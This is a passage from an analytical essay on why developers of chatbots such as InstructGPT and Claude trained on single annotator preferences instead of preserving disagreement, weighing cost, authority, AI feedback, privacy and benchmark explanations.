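The explanation doesn't fit Anthropic's 2022 work, where annotators interpreted the criteria for themselves. Bai and colleagues describe their Slack channel with annotators as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems, although Coyne argues that the researchers diluted the annotators' independence by discussing hard cases there. OpenAI, not Anthropic, used a chat room to settle edge cases. If Anthropic's annotators were giving evidence about what people find helpful, their disagreements were part of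 that evidence, so collecting one choice per comparison needs another explanation, such as cost.

Jury learning may not fit the authority category either. Coyne says that annotators gain authority by being a random or representative sample, and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions. A developer who hand-picks twelve jurors and can replace them at any time meets neither condition. By this test, such a jury extends the developer's view about whose opinions should count. The jury would come closer to having authority if a community chose it and the platform accepted its verdicts.

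### Making the disagreement go away

Developers who treat disagreement as a sign of unclear instructions can reduce it by making the instructions more specific. OpenAI's evaluation instructions told annotators to mark down overly long answers, and Alibaba's labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5 included conciseness. Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data, and under a rule that favours short answers, some of that disagreement counts as annotator error.

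Developers can also separate criteria that can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) presents a training method in which annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The paper presents this higher agreement as an advantage of the method. Anthropic and Meta also collected the two kinds of judgment separately.

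Some of the lost disagreement was probably about how to trade one criterion against the other. When annotators judge the criteria separately, the developer makes that trade-off by choosing how to combine the scores, and the data no longer records any disagreement among annotators about it.

Coyne also recommends separate tasks, but his aim is that each task could give annotators a different role, not to raise agreement. In his scheme, the developer may decide questions of style, partly because it owns the chatbot. What counts as offensive should depend on a community's views, and representative annotators should decide whether the chatbot takes a position on divisive political questions.

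If this is right, current practice is easier to defend for some disagreements than for others. Much of the disagreement Zhang and colleagues found was about length, format and taste, where a developer can reasonably choose a house style. But I would put less weight on the property argument when users want different things, since a company loses little by giving one person a short answer and another a long one.

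### One chatbot for everybody

A company with one default chatbot has to choose one way for it to behave. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggest approaches much like the methods in this literature. They write that when a text mostly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to annotators from that group. They also propose models that can take on the preferences of different groups, but warn that somebody would have to decide which groups to include. OpenAI's researchers therefore knew about the alternatives in 2022, the year Gordon and colleagues published jury learning.

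The training method gave them little reason to preserve vote splits. InstructGPT's β, the cost of straying from the reference model, was 0.02, well below the lowest value in the earlier example of how 60% becomes 98%. On the same assumptions, the results are:

| Annotators who prefer A | How often the chatbot writes A at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 88% |
| 55% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% |

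Actual training stops well short of this limit, and OpenAI also mixed in other training objectives. But with a β this low, a soft label would still mostly matter where it changed which response ranked first. No developer has given this as a reason, so it remains an inference from the published settings.

Developers can handle contested questions with a written policy instead. Under the policy in Google's report on the first Gemini models, as Chalkidis quotes it, answers should be neutral and based on consensus facts, or give several perspectives where there is no consensus. This is close to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, and it doesn't require counting votes. Someone still has to decide which questions lack a consensus, and annotators' disagreements could help with that.

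A developer who needs a default could still use annotator models to choose it deliberately, as a moderator does with a jury, or to adapt the chatbot to each user.

### Written principles, AI feedback and automatic checks

Human comparisons have also become a smaller part of training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a language model compares responses using a list of written principles. Coyne cites early studies in which AI feedback did about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, at a much lower cost. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, so there may be no human votes to preserve.

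Developers have confirmed parts of this. Meta's report on Llama 3 says that most of its training data was model-generated. Anthropic's documents for Claude 2 describe explicit values as a benefit of using a constitution, since human feedback leaves them implicit. That is an argument of principle against relying on annotators' votes, because anyone can read and criticise a written rule, while a reward model's values are hard to inspect.

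Chalkidis offers three hypotheses for why companies now publish so little about annotators: the use of AI feedback, a shift of attention towards reasoning and tool use, and a lack of anything new to report about human feedback. He doesn't rule out commercial secrecy.

This explanation is only partial, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already designed their 2022 pipelines around single human choices before AI feedback became common. The Claude 4 system card also indicates that human comparisons haven't disappeared. And AI feedback doesn't resolve the underlying disagreement. Two people can accept the principle "avoid offensive language" and still disagree about a particular joke, and the label then depends on how the language model interprets the principle.

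### Did developers know who had voted?

Recording who cast each vote and which groups they belong to carries the privacy risks discussed under jury learning. *BA-DPO* (2026), which models individual annotators to remove their systematic biases from training, recommends treating both the identifiers and the estimates about each person as personal data. This advice comes from researchers, so it doesn't show whether privacy concerns affected any developer's decision.

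The early papers suggest that a lack of annotator identifiers wasn't the obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups to test the reward model, so they must have known who made each comparison. Bai and colleagues knew which annotators had contributed the most.

Demographic information was harder to use. OpenAI says that it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria "for legal reasons", so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Later, 19 annotators answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds, but it was anonymous, so OpenAI couldn't connect the answers to anyone's votes. This would have prevented a jury with seats for particular groups, but not a jury of individual annotators or a model that learned each person's preferences.

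Privacy better explains the limits on outside researchers. The public version of Anthropic's 2022 data, one of the most widely used preference datasets, has about 160,000 pairs of responses, one accepted and one rejected. It doesn't show which pairs came from the same person, so researchers can't use it to train annotator models.

### Benchmarks with one right answer

Developers often compare reward models on benchmarks such as RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues released in 2024. Each item has a response marked as better, and a reward model gets credit for giving it the higher score. On a pair that splits annotators 60/40, a model whose score gap of 0.41 correctly predicts the split gets no more credit than one with a gap of 5.

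Judging reward models only by accuracy could easily hide the benefit of a distributional one. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' distributional reward model identified contested pairs better than an ordinary one but was not more accurate, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to switch.

But RewardBench appeared two years after the InstructGPT and Anthropic papers, so it can't explain the choices made in them. Ouyang and colleagues also measured their reward model's log loss, which does penalise overconfidence. No developer seems to have cited benchmarks as a reason to ignore disagreement, though benchmarks may have helped keep that practice in place.

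### Would it have improved the chatbot?

Perhaps developers weren't convinced that the extra work was worthwhile. Ouyang and colleagues discuss the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when developers train it to behave as intended, and warn that "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". They don't apply this warning to annotator models, but Xu and colleagues, who want developers to preserve disagreement, concede that doing so requires more money and computation.

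OpenAI also had a result that made individual differences look unimportant. It trained reward models on four of its five groups of annotators and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out annotators 69.6% of the time. A drop of less than three points is reassuring for a developer that wants one reward model for everybody. But all the annotators had passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about people with quite different views. The reward models also had no information about who was choosing, so the experiment couldn't show how much that information would improve predictions.

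Public research does not appear to have shown a benefit at the scale of the leading chatbots. The experiments on preference data in the previous sections mostly used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many tested only the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues also question whether annotators' preferences are stable enough to be worth personalising for. The lack of public evidence may mean that developers tried the methods and found that they didn't work well enough, but it may equally mean that developers never tried them or didn't publish the results.

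### Where developers have moved

Some developers have gone further than the early papers. Anthropic worked on an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 US adults helped write the principles for a language model. According to Chalkidis, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and engaged more readily with contentious topics.

OpenAI published a similar project, called collective alignment, in August 2025. The company asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the models' intended behaviour. It then changed parts of the Model Spec in response to the differences.

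Both projects use disagreement to revise written rules rather than to train a reward model on each participant's choices. OpenAI also kept the final decision about what to change. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the model. He warns that a company can blur this difference by presenting a process as representative while keeping control of it, so that responsibility for the results seems to shift to the public.

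Annotator-level data have also become easier to find. NVIDIA has added individual annotations to HelpSteer2, and datasets such as MultiPref and PRISM include them too. Chalkidis cautions that it is unclear how closely public datasets resemble the ones companies use internally.

The most visible change is personalisation. ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions about tone and length, and it can draw on details from earlier conversations. A user who wants short answers can get them even if most annotators preferred long ones. This handles many differences of taste without an annotator model, because the user's wishes go into the prompt. It does less for users who never state a preference, and nothing for people who are affected by a chatbot's answers but don't use it.

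### Which explanations have the most support?

The table ranks the explanations, with the best supported at the top.

| Explanation | Has a developer said so? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair buys more pairs | Yes, OpenAI | Doesn't explain the lack of annotator models |
| Annotators apply the developer's standard | Yes, OpenAI | Doesn't fit Anthropic's 2022 work |
| AI feedback and automatic checks replaced many human votes | In part, Anthropic and Meta | Came too late for the first pipelines |
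| One default chatbot can't suit everyone | In part, OpenAI | Developers could still choose the default with a jury, or personalise |
| Nobody has shown gains at large scale | No | May be a result of not trying |
| Identities are private or unrecorded | In part, OpenAI on hiring by demographics | Developers knew who had voted |
| Benchmarks reward a single answer | No | RewardBench came after the first pipelines |

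The top two reasons reinforce each other. If annotators are standing in for the developer, a second opinion on the same pair is mainly a check for mistakes, and paying for five is hard to justify. A developer that wanted to know how the public disagrees about an answer would have a reason to pay for them, but OpenAI's 2022 paper describes a different goal, and later documents rarely include enough detail about annotators to show whether the goal has changed.
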